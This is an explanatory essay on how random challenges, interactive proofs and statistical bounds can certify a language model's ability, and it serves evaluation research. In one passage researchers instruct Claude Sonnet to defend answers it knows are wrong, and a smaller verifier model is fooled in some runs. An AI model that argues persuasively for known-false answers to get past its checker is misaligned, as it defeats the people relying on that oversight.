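After Transcript Learning, the model gave a correct answer without a valid proof for 38.5% of the pairs. This is probably because the GCD is much easier to guess than the witness. Two large numbers drawn uniformly have a GCD of 1 about 61% of the time, while the witness changes from pair to pair. The models also receive numbers in base 210, where the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

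Training with verifier feedback improved the proofs but took more than a month on one graphics processor, while each run with annotated examples took about 75 minutes. The models trained on these examples also proved more answers than they could have by carrying out only as many steps of Euclid's algorithm as the examples showed.

### Proving one answer and proving an ability

A valid witness for 212 and 159 proves that their GCD is 53, even if the prover is usually wrong or is trying to cheat. High average accuracy can't guarantee that the answer for a particular pair is correct. But a valid witness for one pair doesn't prove that the prover will get the next pair right, so the verifier still needs random challenges to show that the prover can compute GCDs in general.

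Amit and colleagues measure how often a model gives a right answer with a valid proof on random inputs. This tests a different ability from giving the answer alone. The model trained by Transcript Learning has an error rate of 1.2% if only the answer counts, but 39.7% if an unproved answer counts as wrong. A tester who wants to know whether the model can compute GCDs should use the first figure, since the right answers are easy to compute for comparison. If there is no other way to check an answer, the tester can't tell whether it is right without a valid proof.

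In the cup task, the prover could offer the row after every step as its proof. If the final order is wrong, at least one of the 20 steps must be wrong, but there may be only one. In that case, a verifier that checks one random step would miss the error 19 times out of 20. It would need 59 such checks to bring the chance of missing the error below 5%, whereas checking all 20 steps once would always find it. Small random checks save work only if each has a good chance of exposing an error, as in Freivalds' test.

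### Checkers who make mistakes

The discussion so far assumes that the verifier carries out every check correctly. If a program rejects 1 in 100 right answers at random because of their formatting, a perfect model is as likely to fail as a model with a 1% error rate whose answers are checked correctly. People checking by hand may make more mistakes. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc work out what a review can guarantee when the person checking a model's claim sometimes makes mistakes.

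Suppose a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and the person performs the check correctly with probability at least c. In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever the person makes a mistake, so it passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). For Freivalds' test, q is 1/2, so the bound rises from 0.5 to 0.55 if the person performs 9 in 10 checks correctly.

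The reviewer keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by the bound of 0.55, which multiplies it by about 1.8. A failed check sets the score to zero and ends the review with a rejection. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim at 5% or less, the reviewer accepts only when the score reaches 20. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limit holds whatever the prover does, even if it adapts its replies during the review. If the claim is false, the prover passes each check at most 55% of the time, so the score doesn't grow on average. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

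But each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. A true claim is sure to pass a check if the model replies adequately and the person checks correctly. Zhang and colleagues prove that if these have probabilities of at least a and c in every round, a true claim passes n checks with probability at least (a × c)ⁿ. In the example above, the reviewer needs six checks, because five bring the score only to 19.9. Even if the model always replies adequately, the guaranteed minimum probability of accepting a true claim is then only 0.9⁶, or 53%. A reviewer who never made a mistake would need five checks and would always accept a true claim from such a model.

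The verifier must therefore run enough checks to limit false passes but few enough to limit false fails, and sometimes no number does both. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the product of two 20-by-20 matrices. They want to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. One reviewer multiplies the matrices directly, while another spends the same total effort on five Freivalds checks.

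| Method | Assumed chance of performing a check correctly | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 93.8% | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five Freivalds checks | about 99% each | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The direct multiplication would settle the claim if done correctly, but one mistake could let a false claim pass, so it misses the 5% target. The Freivalds checks meet both targets because each is easier and a false claim has to pass all five. Four checks would allow too many false passes, and six would allow too many false fails.

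The error bounds are theorems, but the reliability figures in this example are assumed, and nobody has measured them on people. The outcome depends on these figures. If the researchers halve the assumed mental load of the direct multiplication, its bound on false passes falls to 3.4% and it also meets both targets.

Splitting a review into separate checks can also make it impractically long. In another example, a conference schedule has to satisfy 100 requirements, and the reviewer checks one at random each time, with a 90% chance of judging it correctly. If only one requirement fails, the reviewer needs 332 passed checks to reduce the chance of missing it to the 5% target. The reviewer can also follow up suspicious entries without losing this guarantee, as long as a fixed share of the checks stays random. But only the random checks are certain to count towards the guarantee, so if they make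 up a fifth of the total, the reviewer needs 1,663 passed checks.

### Language models as verifiers

A language model can also act as the verifier. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) call this *prover-verifier deliberation*. One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims that the verifier can check separately. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. The prover may then defend its answer or change it, and the exchange continues for up to 12 rounds. Sedoc and colleagues note that the guarantees of interactive proofs don't carry over, because the verifier may miss errors or reject good arguments.

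The later paper by Zhang and colleagues reports how often verifiers accepted the prover's first answer unchanged in simulations without human participants. GPQA Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions, and the part of Humanity's Last Exam used here contains 513 harder questions from many subjects.

| Prover and verifier | Questions | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
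|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

Haiku accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones on the science questions, but on the harder questions it accepted wrong answers slightly more often. The researchers suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

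The researchers also told Sonnet the correct answers to the science questions and instructed it to argue for a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. When they added that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing, the number rose to 18, a difference that could be due to chance. These runs tested only two of the many strategies that a soundness error has to cover.

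## How the chance of a wrong verdict falls with the number of challenges

A verifier that draws its challenges independently and marks every answer correctly can still reach the wrong verdict. An incapable prover may happen to get challenges it can answer, and a capable one may make mistakes. The chance of a wrong verdict depends on the number of challenges and on how many wrong answers the verifier allows.

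### Passing only if every answer is right

The strictest rule is to fail the prover after a single wrong answer. A prover with error rate e answers a random challenge correctly with probability 1 − e, so it answers k independent challenges correctly with probability (1 − e)ᵏ. If the verifier wants this to be at most d, it needs

k ≥ ln(1/d) / ln(1/(1 − e)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. When e is small, ln(1/(1 − e)) is only slightly larger than e, so the simpler formula k = ln(1/d)/e gives almost the same number and is always on the safe side. For a target of one in a million, ln(1/d) is about 13.8.

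| Error rate of the incapable prover | Challenges needed | By the simpler formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 28 |
| 10% | 132 | 139 |
| 1% | 1,375 | 1,382 |
| 0.1% | 13,809 | 13,816 |

Under this rule, reducing the chance of a false pass from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many challenges, but detecting an error rate ten times smaller takes about ten times as many.

The rule also often rejects capable models. The 99% accurate model described earlier passes 100 challenges only 37% of the time. With 1,375 challenges, even a 99.9% accurate model passes only about 25% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a model needs an error rate below about 1 in 27,000, which is about 270 times lower than the 1% error rate the test was meant to detect. Changing the number of challenges shifts both error rates but leaves their ratio about the same.

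A perfect score doesn't show that the error rate is zero. The standard error is usually calculated as the square root of p(1 − p)/k, where p is the observed share of right answers and k is the number of challenges. After 100 right answers out of 100, it is exactly zero. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against treating this as certainty about the model's accuracy. The tester can instead look for error rates that would make a perfect score unlikely. A model with an error rate of 2.95% gets 100 answers in a row right 5% of the time, so a perfect score on 100 challenges is good evidence against error rates above 3%, but not against 1%. In general, k right answers in a row are evidence against error rates above about 3/k at this 5% level.

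### Allowing a few mistakes

Language models sometimes get problems wrong that they can usually solve. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count the items in strings of identical items, one string of each length in ascending order. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model gave an exact answer at some length beyond its first mistake. Accuracy also stayed close to 100% until the model neared its limit, which suggests that the later exact answers were not just lucky guesses. Dai and Fan therefore don't use the first mistake as their measure. They point out that testing more lengths can only make the first mistake come earlier, so its position depends on which lengths are tested as well as on the model.

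The remedy is a pass mark below 100%. The next table shows what happens with 100 challenges if the verifier should pass models that are 99% accurate and fail models that are 90% accurate.

| Mistakes allowed | 90% accurate model passes | 99% accurate model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% | 63% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 0.05% |

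With 100 challenges, moving the pass mark makes one kind of wrong verdict rarer but the other more common. Sending more challenges makes both rarer, because each model's score tends to be closer to its true accuracy, and the pass mark lies between the two models' true accuracies.

### Shieber's argument from a sample to a general capacity

Shieber developed this argument in reply to the philosopher Ned Block, who held that a machine's behaviour in a Turing test can't establish a general capacity for sensible conversation, because monkeys at typewriters might produce sensible replies by luck. Repeating the test only changes the odds, and no number of good replies logically implies that the next one will be good. Shieber accepted the logical point but argued that the remaining doubt can be made too small to matter in practice.

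His analogy is a black dartboard with a red region of unknown size. The board stands for all possible inputs, and the red region for the inputs that the prover answers correctly. If darts land uniformly at random and 75% of them hit red, the red region probably covers about 75% of the board. Four darts give only weak evidence of this, because a board that is half red gets at least three red hits out of four with probability 5/16, or 31%. With 100 darts, the same board gets at least 75 red hits about once in 3.5 million tries.

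Shieber's example keeps one half as the threshold for a general capacity and passes a prover that is right on more than 75% of the sample. We can see why false passes become exponentially rare by giving the prover a score that starts at 1, triples after every right answer, and stays the same after every wrong one.

1. If at least three quarters of k answers are right, the score reaches at least 3^(3k/4), which is about 2.28ᵏ.
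2. A prover that is right half the time multiplies its score by 3 or by 1 with equal probability, so by 2 on average. Because the challenges are independent, its average score after k challenges is 2ᵏ. A less accurate prover has a lower average.
3. A quantity that is never negative can reach c times its average with probability at most 1/c. Otherwise those cases alone would push the average above its actual value.
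4. The prover therefore passes with probability at most (2/2.28)ᵏ, or about 0.877ᵏ. This equals exp(−0.131k), where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Shieber used a rougher textbook version, a Chernoff bound, and counted wrong answers instead. A prover that is right half the time makes k/2 mistakes on average, but it can make at most k/4, half that average, and still pass. The probability of falling a fraction s or more below an average of μ is at most exp(−μs²/2). With μ = k/2 and s = 1/2, this gives exp(−k/16).

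MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives another general bound. If each answer counts as 0 or 1, the number of right answers exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/k). For a prover with 50% accuracy to get at least 75% right, t is k/4, so the bound is exp(−k/8). This is the square of Shieber's bound, so half as many challenges give the same guarantee. The table compares both bounds with the exact probability.

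| Challenges | Shieber's bound | Hoeffding's bound | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 3.5 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 48 |
| 100 | 1 in 518 | 1 in 268,000 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 300 | 1 in 139 million | 1 in 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |

Shieber's paper correctly gives the chance of a wrong verdict as about 1 in 500 for 100 challenges and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. For 300 challenges it gives 1 in 10¹⁰, but the formula gives 1 in 139 million. Reaching 1 in 10¹⁰ would take 369 challenges. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006), a shorter version of the argument, contains the same error. Both papers add that, at a rate of 1 in 10¹⁰, a test of everyone on Earth would produce no false passes. With 300 challenges, Shieber's bound would allow about 58 false passes among 8 billion incapable test-takers, but Hoeffding's bound allows far fewer than one, so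 Shieber's conclusion is still correct.

Bounding the chance of a false fail, in which a capable prover scores below the 75% pass mark, requires a second, higher threshold for a capable prover's accuracy. Shieber supposes that such a prover is right on more than 90% of inputs. For a prover with exactly 90% accuracy, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a false fail after k challenges by exp(−0.045k), which is about 1 in 90 for 100 challenges. The scoring method above, applied to wrong answers, gives a tighter bound of exp(−0.092k), or about 1 in 10,000 for 100 challenges. The exact probability for 100 challenges is about 1 in 240,000.

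The test gives no useful guarantee for provers close to the pass mark. A model that is 75% accurate passes about half the time, however many challenges the verifier sends. Under Shieber's definition, that model is capable because its accuracy is above 50%, so the test gives the wrong verdict about half the time.

### Choosing the pass mark and the number of challenges

The scoring method works for any pass mark m and any true accuracy p. Its best version bounds the probability of a wrong verdict by exp(−kD), where

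D = m ln(m/p) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m)/(1 − p)).

The formula bounds the chance of a false pass when p is below the pass mark m, and the chance of a false fail when p is above it. If m is 100%, D is ln(1/p) and the bound becomes pᵏ, the formula for the strictest rule.

In the cup task, suppose the verifier wants to fail models that are at most 90% accurate and pass models that are at least 99% accurate, with at most a one in a million chance of error either way. It can send 550 challenges and allow 22 mistakes, a pass mark of 96%. A model with 90% accuracy makes 55 mistakes on average, and one with 99% accuracy makes 5.5. The formula gives upper bounds of about 9 in 10 million on the chance of a false pass and about 2 in 10 million on the chance of a false fail. If the verifier allowed no mistakes, 132 challenges would be enough to keep the chance of a false pass below one in a million, but the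 99% accurate model would pass only 27% of the time.

Dai and Fan use the same formula to check whether a model could fake an ability to count. Their measure requires exact answers at more than half the lengths up to the model's limit. Suppose a model has lost count but can narrow the answer to four equally likely values. The probability that it guesses correctly at more than half of 97 lengths is below one in a million. If every answer had to be right, ten lengths would be enough, so tolerating mistakes means testing many more lengths. The calculation assumes independent guesses, and it doesn't rule out that a model that can count to 50 slightly raises its score through lucky guesses at greater lengths.

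The number of challenges needed depends more on the gap between the pass mark and the accuracy to rule out than on the target probability of a wrong verdict. Shieber notes that moving these thresholds changes only the constant c in the bound exp(−ck), where k is the number of challenges, but this constant can determine whether a test is practical. For a pass mark m and an accuracy to rule out l, c is (m − l)²/(2(1 − l)). Reaching a one-in-a-million bound takes about 221 challenges when l is 50% and m is 75%, and about 5,500 when l is 98% and m is 99%.

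The number of challenges required also depends on the bound used. For 98% and 99%, the formula with D requires about 4,400, while Hoeffding's inequality requires about 69,000 because it depends only on the gap, not on how rare mistakes are.

### Why exponential decay matters

The bounds so far assume that all the challenges are independent. A weaker condition is *pairwise independence*, which means that any two challenges are independent, although three or more together may not be. *Probabilistic Preliminaries for Lecture Notes on Property Testing* (Goldreich, 2015) shows that under full independence the error bound falls exponentially with the number of challenges k, while the general bound under pairwise independence falls only in proportion to 1/k.

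A prover that is right half the time has at most a 4/k chance of passing a test that requires 75% right answers on k pairwise independent challenges. This bound comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the chance that a quantity differs from its average by t or more to its variance divided by t². The variance measures how widely the quantity spreads around its average. Here, the share of right answers has an average of 1/2 and a variance of 1/(4k). Passing requires a share at least 1/4 above the average, so the probability is at most 1/(4k) divided by 1/16, or 4/k.

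| Target for false passes | Independent, by Shieber's bound | Pairwise independent, by Chebyshev's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 111 | 4,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 221 | 4 million |
| 1 in a billion | 332 | 4 billion |

When challenges are only pairwise independent, the chance of a wrong verdict can fall about as slowly as Chebyshev's inequality suggests. Suppose a verifier tosses ten coins and asks a yes-or-no question about each of the 1,023 ways to select one or more of them. The answer is yes if the selected coins show an odd number of heads. Each answer is yes half the time, and any two of the answers are independent. But if all ten coins land tails, every answer is no. A prover that always answers no therefore passes all 1,023 questions with probability 1/1,024. If the answers were fully independent, the probability would be 1/2¹⁰²³.

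Pairwise independence is useful because it saves random bits. Chor and Goldreich, in *On the Power of Two-Points Based Sampling*, pick two elements at random and compute a long pairwise independent sequence from them. The saving matters little in the cup task, where even 221 challenges with 20 steps take only about 30,000 random bits, which a computer can produce almost instantly. For cases where random bits are scarce, Goldreich's *A Sample of Samplers* describes a method that uses few of them while the number of samples still grows only with ln(1/d).

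Full independence doesn't change how the number of challenges grows as the gap shrinks, though. Goldreich stresses that the two methods differ only in how the sample size depends on the error probability. In both general bounds, halving the gap takes four times as many challenges.

### Testing many models, or one model many times

A false pass that is unlikely in one test can become likely over many tests. Suppose a tester screens 1,000 incapable models, each with 50% accuracy, on 100 challenges with a 75% pass mark. Shieber's bound guarantees only that the expected number of false passes is below about two. With 300 challenges, the chance of any false pass among the 1,000 models is below 1 in 100,000.

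These totals come from the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. This holds even if the models resemble each other and tend to pass or fail together. To test ten times as many models while keeping the same bound on the chance of any wrong verdict, the tester needs about 37 more challenges per test with exponential decay, but ten times as many per test with the bound of 4/k.

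A developer who keeps resubmitting the same model gains in the same way. If an incapable model has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts, even with new challenges each time. If its chance per attempt is one in a million, its chance of passing at least once in 1,000 attempts is at most one in a thousand. The verifier has to count every attempt, including any the developer doesn't report.

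Stopping early, like allowing extra attempts, can raise the chance of a wrong pass. Suppose the verifier plans 100 challenges but, from the fourth challenge on, ends the test with a pass as soon as at least three quarters of the answers so far are right. A prover with 50% accuracy then passes at least 31% of the time, because that is its chance of answering at least three of the first four challenges correctly.

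The verifier can safely stop early by using a version of the score from Shieber's example. It multiplies the score by 1.5 after a right answer, instead of tripling it, and halves it after a wrong one. For a prover that is right half the time, the score stays the same on average. As with the reviewer's score in the section on checking answers, the chance that this prover's score ever reaches one million is at most one in a million, so the verifier can stop and pass a prover as soon as its score does. A prover with 90% accuracy usually reaches that score in about 50 challenges, while the fixed test needs about 90 by exact calculation. An incapable prover may never reach it, so the verifier also needs a maximum number of challenges, after which it fails the prover.

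Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cer-Eval*, study the related problem of estimating a model's accuracy while the test is still running. They warn that if testers keep re-evaluating a model in the ordinary way as new data arrive, the chance of at least one wrong conclusion approaches certainty. Their method estimates accuracy to within ε and keeps the total chance of error below δ. The number of questions it needs grows in proportion to (ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/ε))/ε². The ln ln(1/ε) term comes from allowing the test to stop at any time, and they prove that no method can do better in general. Fewer questions are needed when the model performs consistently within groups of similar questions. By concentrating on the less predictable groups, they used 20% to 40% fewer questions to test GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on three benchmarks.

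Repeating one challenge is different from drawing new ones. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) defines *pass^k* as the chance that all k attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, *pass^k* is pᵏ. This formula works for a single task, but it can be far off if p is an average over many tasks.

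*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested each model 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim.

| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks solved all 20 times | Average success to the 20th power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.0002% |

The models solved far more tasks all 20 times than would be expected from the last column, because some tasks were consistently easy and others consistently hard. Qwen solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once and never solved the rest. A verifier that sends the same cup challenge 20 times therefore learns how reliable the model is on that challenge, but very little about other challenges. Only new random challenges reduce the chance of a false pass at the rates given above.

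### The chance that a passing model is capable

A false-pass probability of one in a million means that an incapable model would pass one time in a million. The probability that a model that has passed is incapable may differ, because it also depends on how common capable models were among those tested.

Suppose a tester receives 10,000 models, of which 100 are 99% accurate at the cup task and 9,900 are 90% accurate. Each gets 100 challenges and passes if it makes at most four mistakes. Almost all of the capable models pass. Each incapable model has only a 2.4% chance of passing, but about 235 of the 9,900 pass. So only about 30% of the models that pass are capable.

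Bayes' law gives the same result using odds. The odds that a model is capable start at 1 to 99. A pass multiplies them by about 42, the ratio of a capable model's chance of passing (99.7%) to an incapable model's (2.4%). The new odds are 42 to 99, a probability of 30%. With the longer test of 550 challenges, a pass multiplies the odds by about a million or more, and only about 1 in 10,000 of the models that pass are incapable.

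Bradford and Wollowski overlooked this in the graph game, and Shieber does something similar. He calculates how often an incapable agent would pass, then describes the result as the probability that an agent that has passed is incapable. The two probabilities are close only if capable agents aren't too rare to begin with. But a long enough test can overcome almost any starting odds. If only one model in a billion were capable, a model that passed a test of 550 challenges would probably still be incapable, whereas one that passed a test of 1,100 with the same pass mark would probably be capable.

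The starting odds are often unknown, especially for a new kind of model. A false-pass bound doesn't depend on them. It limits how often a model without the ability would pass, and readers can combine it with their own view of how common the ability is.

### Leyton-Brown and Shoham's test of understanding

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, apply these methods to the question of whether an agent, human or machine, understands a subject. They define a subject as a set of questions, a probability for each, and a rule that scores every possible answer from 0 to 1. An agent understands the subject if it meets two conditions:

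- Its average score over all questions is at least the *passing grade*, for example 0.7.
- It almost never gives a *ridiculous answer*, which is one that scores 0.

The second condition reflects the idea that someone who understands a subject may make mistakes, but not absurd ones. "I don't know" can be a ridiculous answer to 1 + 1 but a good answer to an unsolved problem. Leyton-Brown and Shoham allow a small rate of ridiculous answers, because no finite sample could establish that an agent never gives them, and because people have lapses too. In their example the limit is 0.052%, and an agent at that rate would answer 100 questions without a ridiculous answer about 95% of the time.

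Their test has three outcomes. The verifier draws questions independently and uses the formula with D to calculate a range of plausible values for the average score and another for the rate of ridiculous answers. The agent passes if both ranges lie entirely on the right side of their limits and fails if either lies entirely on the wrong side. Otherwise the verifier reaches no verdict and needs more questions, so it isn't forced to decide about an agent close to a limit.

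The two conditions need very different sample sizes. These are the results for a 5% chance of a wrong verdict.

| Questions | Plausible average after a score of 0.9 | Highest plausible rate after no ridiculous answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.811 to 0.962 | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.875 to 0.924 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.892 to 0.908 | 0.03% |

Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 1,000 questions for the average score and 10,000 for ridiculous answers. If no ridiculous answers occur, the second condition is the strictest rule again. With an error rate of 0.052% and a 5% chance of a false pass, a little under 6,000 questions are enough. Even three ridiculous answers in 10,000 would make the result inconclusive. Leyton-Brown and Shoham report that the test would take over ten million questions with Hoeffding's inequality. Their formula leaves out a factor of 2, and the correct number is about 5.5 million,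 which is still far too many.

A program can mark 10,000 answers to the cup task in a moment. In subjects where people have to judge each answer, Leyton-Brown and Shoham put the cost at $5 to $50 per item. At $10 each, judging 10,000 answers costs $100,000, and the tester has to pay again whenever the model or the set of questions changes.

They propose to reduce the number of questions needed by asking for explanations. If an agent explains an answer with a definite procedure, such as a program or a formula, the verifier can credit it for every question the procedure covers and sample only from the rest. Suppose half the questions are about multiplication and half about literature, and the agent gives a correct procedure for multiplication. The verifier then needs to ask only about literature, which halves the uncertainty about the whole subject. Without the explanation, halving it would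 take about four times as many questions for the average score and twice as many for ridiculous answers.

The saving depends on two assumptions, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge are optimistic. The agent must have used the procedure it gave, and it must apply that procedure reliably to every question covered. Making the second assumption would defeat the purpose of the cup test, which is to find out whether the model can apply the procedure reliably. A model may describe perfectly how to update the row of cups and still lose track of the row after 15 steps. If the tester runs a program that the model has written, the explanation covers every challenge, but the test then measures whether the model can write the program.

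Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that the language models of the time didn't understand any subject beyond very narrow ones, such as capital cities. They hadn't put a model through their own sampling procedure, but relied on general experience and on examples such as a ChatGPT session from November 2023. The user described three overlapping events, A, B and C, without enough information to tell whether B or C started first. ChatGPT wrote that A started first, then gave the order as B, C, A. Their verdict applies to the models of 2023 and early 2024, and a tester would have to sample a later model afresh to judge it by the same standard.

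## What a pass proves about the model's ability

A pass on a long test is good evidence that a model's error rate is low. Bellare and Goldreich wanted a pass to establish the more practical fact that anyone with access to the prover could use it to solve the problem. Their definition requires an *ability extractor*, an algorithm that solves the problem by sending the prover questions and reading the answers. The definition doesn't refer to anything inside the prover.

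### The definition of a proof of ability

The prover and the verifier both know a string x that specifies the problem, for example which one-way permutation the prover claims to invert. Let p be the probability that the prover passes the test, and let κ (kappa) be the error that the test allows. The test is a proof of ability if it meets two conditions:

- Some prover passes every time.
- A single extractor works for every prover. Whenever p is greater than κ, it solves random instances of the problem in an expected number of steps of at most |x|ᶜ / (p − κ).

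Here |x| is the length of x in bits, and c is a constant that does not depend on x or the prover. The bound is on the expected number of steps because the extractor tosses coins and the instances are random. Each question to the prover counts as one step, however long the prover takes to answer.

Suppose x has 100 bits, c is 2 and κ is zero. If the prover always passes, the extractor needs at most 10,000 steps on average. If the prover passes 1% of the time, the limit rises to a million. In general, the limit rises as p gets closer to κ, and if p is κ or less, the definition sets no limit. A prover from which the extractor can't extract the knowledge therefore passes with probability at most κ, so κ serves as the soundness error.

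### One challenge or many

Both of Bellare and Goldreich's examples use a one-way permutation f on strings of n bits. The verifier can compute f, and the prover claims to be able to invert it, perhaps with special hardware.

In the simpler test, the verifier sends one random string v, and the prover passes if it returns the string y for which f(y) = v. The allowed error is zero. An extractor can send the prover one random string after another and check each reply by computing f. If the prover passes with probability p, the extractor needs 1/p strings on average to get a correct reply. Bellare and Goldreich's extractor also repeats strings, because a prover that makes random choices may fail on a string once and succeed on it the next time.

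The drawback of this test is that the extractor can wait for a string the prover can invert. A prover that can invert only strings beginning with ten zeros passes 1 time in 1,024. The extractor can use this prover to invert those strings, but that doesn't help someone who needs the inverse of a particular string beginning with 1.

In the longer test, the verifier sends 2n random strings at once and the prover must invert them all. The extractor receives a fixed list of 2n random strings and must invert at least one of them. It takes a string from its list, hides it among 2n − 1 new random strings, sends the whole set to the prover and checks the prover's answer for the hidden string. It repeats this many times for each string on its list and each position in the set.

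If p is below 1/2ⁿ, the time limit is long enough for the extractor to try every possible y. The remaining case is p of at least 1/2ⁿ. A prover that could invert fewer than half of all strings in every position would pass with probability at most roughly 1/2²ⁿ, which is below 1/2ⁿ. So in at least one position, the prover can invert at least half of all strings. The chance that it can invert none of the extractor's 2n strings in that position is at most 1/2²ⁿ, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ for n = 100.

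With 2n challenges, the extractor therefore no longer has to wait for a lucky string. A prover that can only invert strings with ten leading zeros has almost no chance of passing. But the extractor only has to invert one string from its list, so it may still be unable to invert a particular string someone wants inverted.

### Yung's assumption, and why the cup task needs a weaker extractor

Yung's earlier test for factoring also comes with an extractor, but it relies on the assumption that factoring is hard. The verifier sends k numbers, each the product of two large primes, and Yung's analysis sets the pass mark at three quarters of them. Yung assumed that a polynomial-time prover without a special algorithm can factor fewer than half of such numbers once they are large enough. (A polynomial-time prover takes a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.)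 Under this assumption, such a prover passes with probability at most exp(−k/16), the same bound as Shieber's.

Yung's extractor has to solve every number that a separate machine gives it. These numbers have the same distribution as the verifier's, so the prover should do about equally well on both.

Bellare and Goldreich don't need to assume a gap between strong and weak provers, because their time limit varies with p. If someone published a fast factoring algorithm, Yung's assumption would be false. A theorem like Bellare and Goldreich's would still be true, but we would learn nothing from it, because the extractor could factor the numbers without querying the prover.

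The cup task already has this problem. An extractor can easily follow the cups itself, so even a verifier that passed every prover would meet the definition. To learn anything about the model, we have to limit the extractor to work simpler than the task. This is possible in the cup task because it has a *random self-reduction*, a way to turn any input into random inputs whose answers reveal the answer to the original.

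### From random inputs to every input

The powers of 2 from the section on checking answers give a small example of a random self-reduction. Suppose someone wants to know which power of 2 leaves the remainder 9 when divided by 11. They draw a random exponent, say 8, and compute the remainder of 2⁸, which is 3. They multiply 9 by 3 to get 27, which leaves the remainder 5, and send the prover 5 instead of 9. The prover answers 4, because 2⁴ = 16 leaves the remainder 5. Multiplying by 2⁸ added 8 to the original exponent, so they subtract 8 from 4 to get −4. The remainders repeat every ten exponents, so they add 10 to get the original exponent, 6.

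The number they send is equally likely to be any of the ten, whichever number they start with. The same method works with a large prime. A prover that inverts only 1% of random inputs can then be used to invert any input, since the extractor can keep disguising the same number until an answer checks out, which takes 100 attempts on average. For this permutation, passing even the test with one challenge therefore proves an ability that covers every input.

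Around 1990, Richard Lipton and, separately, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed this idea into self-correction, a general method for getting reliable answers from programs that are right on most but not all inputs.

Suppose someone wants the final order of the cups for one particular sequence. After each given step, the extractor inserts a random rearrangement and then its inverse, which together leave the cups where they were. It sets aside the last inverse and merges each given step with the inverse just before it, if there is one, and the random rearrangement just after it, so the sequence returns to its original length. It then applies the last inverse to the model's answer for the merged sequence.

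Here is the three-step challenge from the first section after this treatment.

| Step | Given | Random rearrangement inserted after it | Sent to the model | Row of cups afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 1 3 5 4 | 3 5 4 1 2 | 3 4 5 2 1 | 3 4 5 2 1 |
| 2 | 3 1 2 4 5 | 3 5 1 2 4 | 5 2 1 4 3 | 1 4 3 2 5 |
| 3 | 5 2 3 4 1 | 2 4 5 3 1 | 4 5 3 1 2 | 2 5 3 1 4 |

For example, the second step sent to the model merges 4 5 1 3 2 (the inverse of 3 5 4 1 2), the given 3 1 2 4 5 and the random 3 5 1 2 4. If the model makes no mistake, it answers 2 5 3 1 4. The extractor then applies 5 1 4 2 3, the inverse of the last random rearrangement, and gets 4 2 1 5 3, the right answer to the original challenge.

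Every step sent to the model ends with a new random rearrangement, so the step is equally likely to be any of the 120 possible rearrangements, whatever came before. The whole sequence therefore has the same distribution as the verifier's random challenges, even if the original sequence was highly regular, such as 3 1 2 4 5 repeated 20 times.

The extractor's work is much simpler than the task. It builds each step separately, using at most three rearrangements, and undoes one rearrangement at the end. It never follows a cup through the sequence, so the information about where the cups end up has to come from the model.

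### Taking a majority vote

In the cup task, the extractor can't check an answer without doing the task itself. Instead, it disguises the same sequence k times with new random rearrangements, sends each version in a new conversation, undoes the last rearrangement each time, and accepts the answer that comes up in more than half of the k conversations.

Suppose the model's error rate on random sequences is e, and e is below one half. Each vote is then wrong with probability e, independently of the others, so there are ke wrong votes on average. The vote can fail only if at least k/2 are wrong, which is k(1/2 − e) more than the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most

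exp(−2k(1/2 − e)²).

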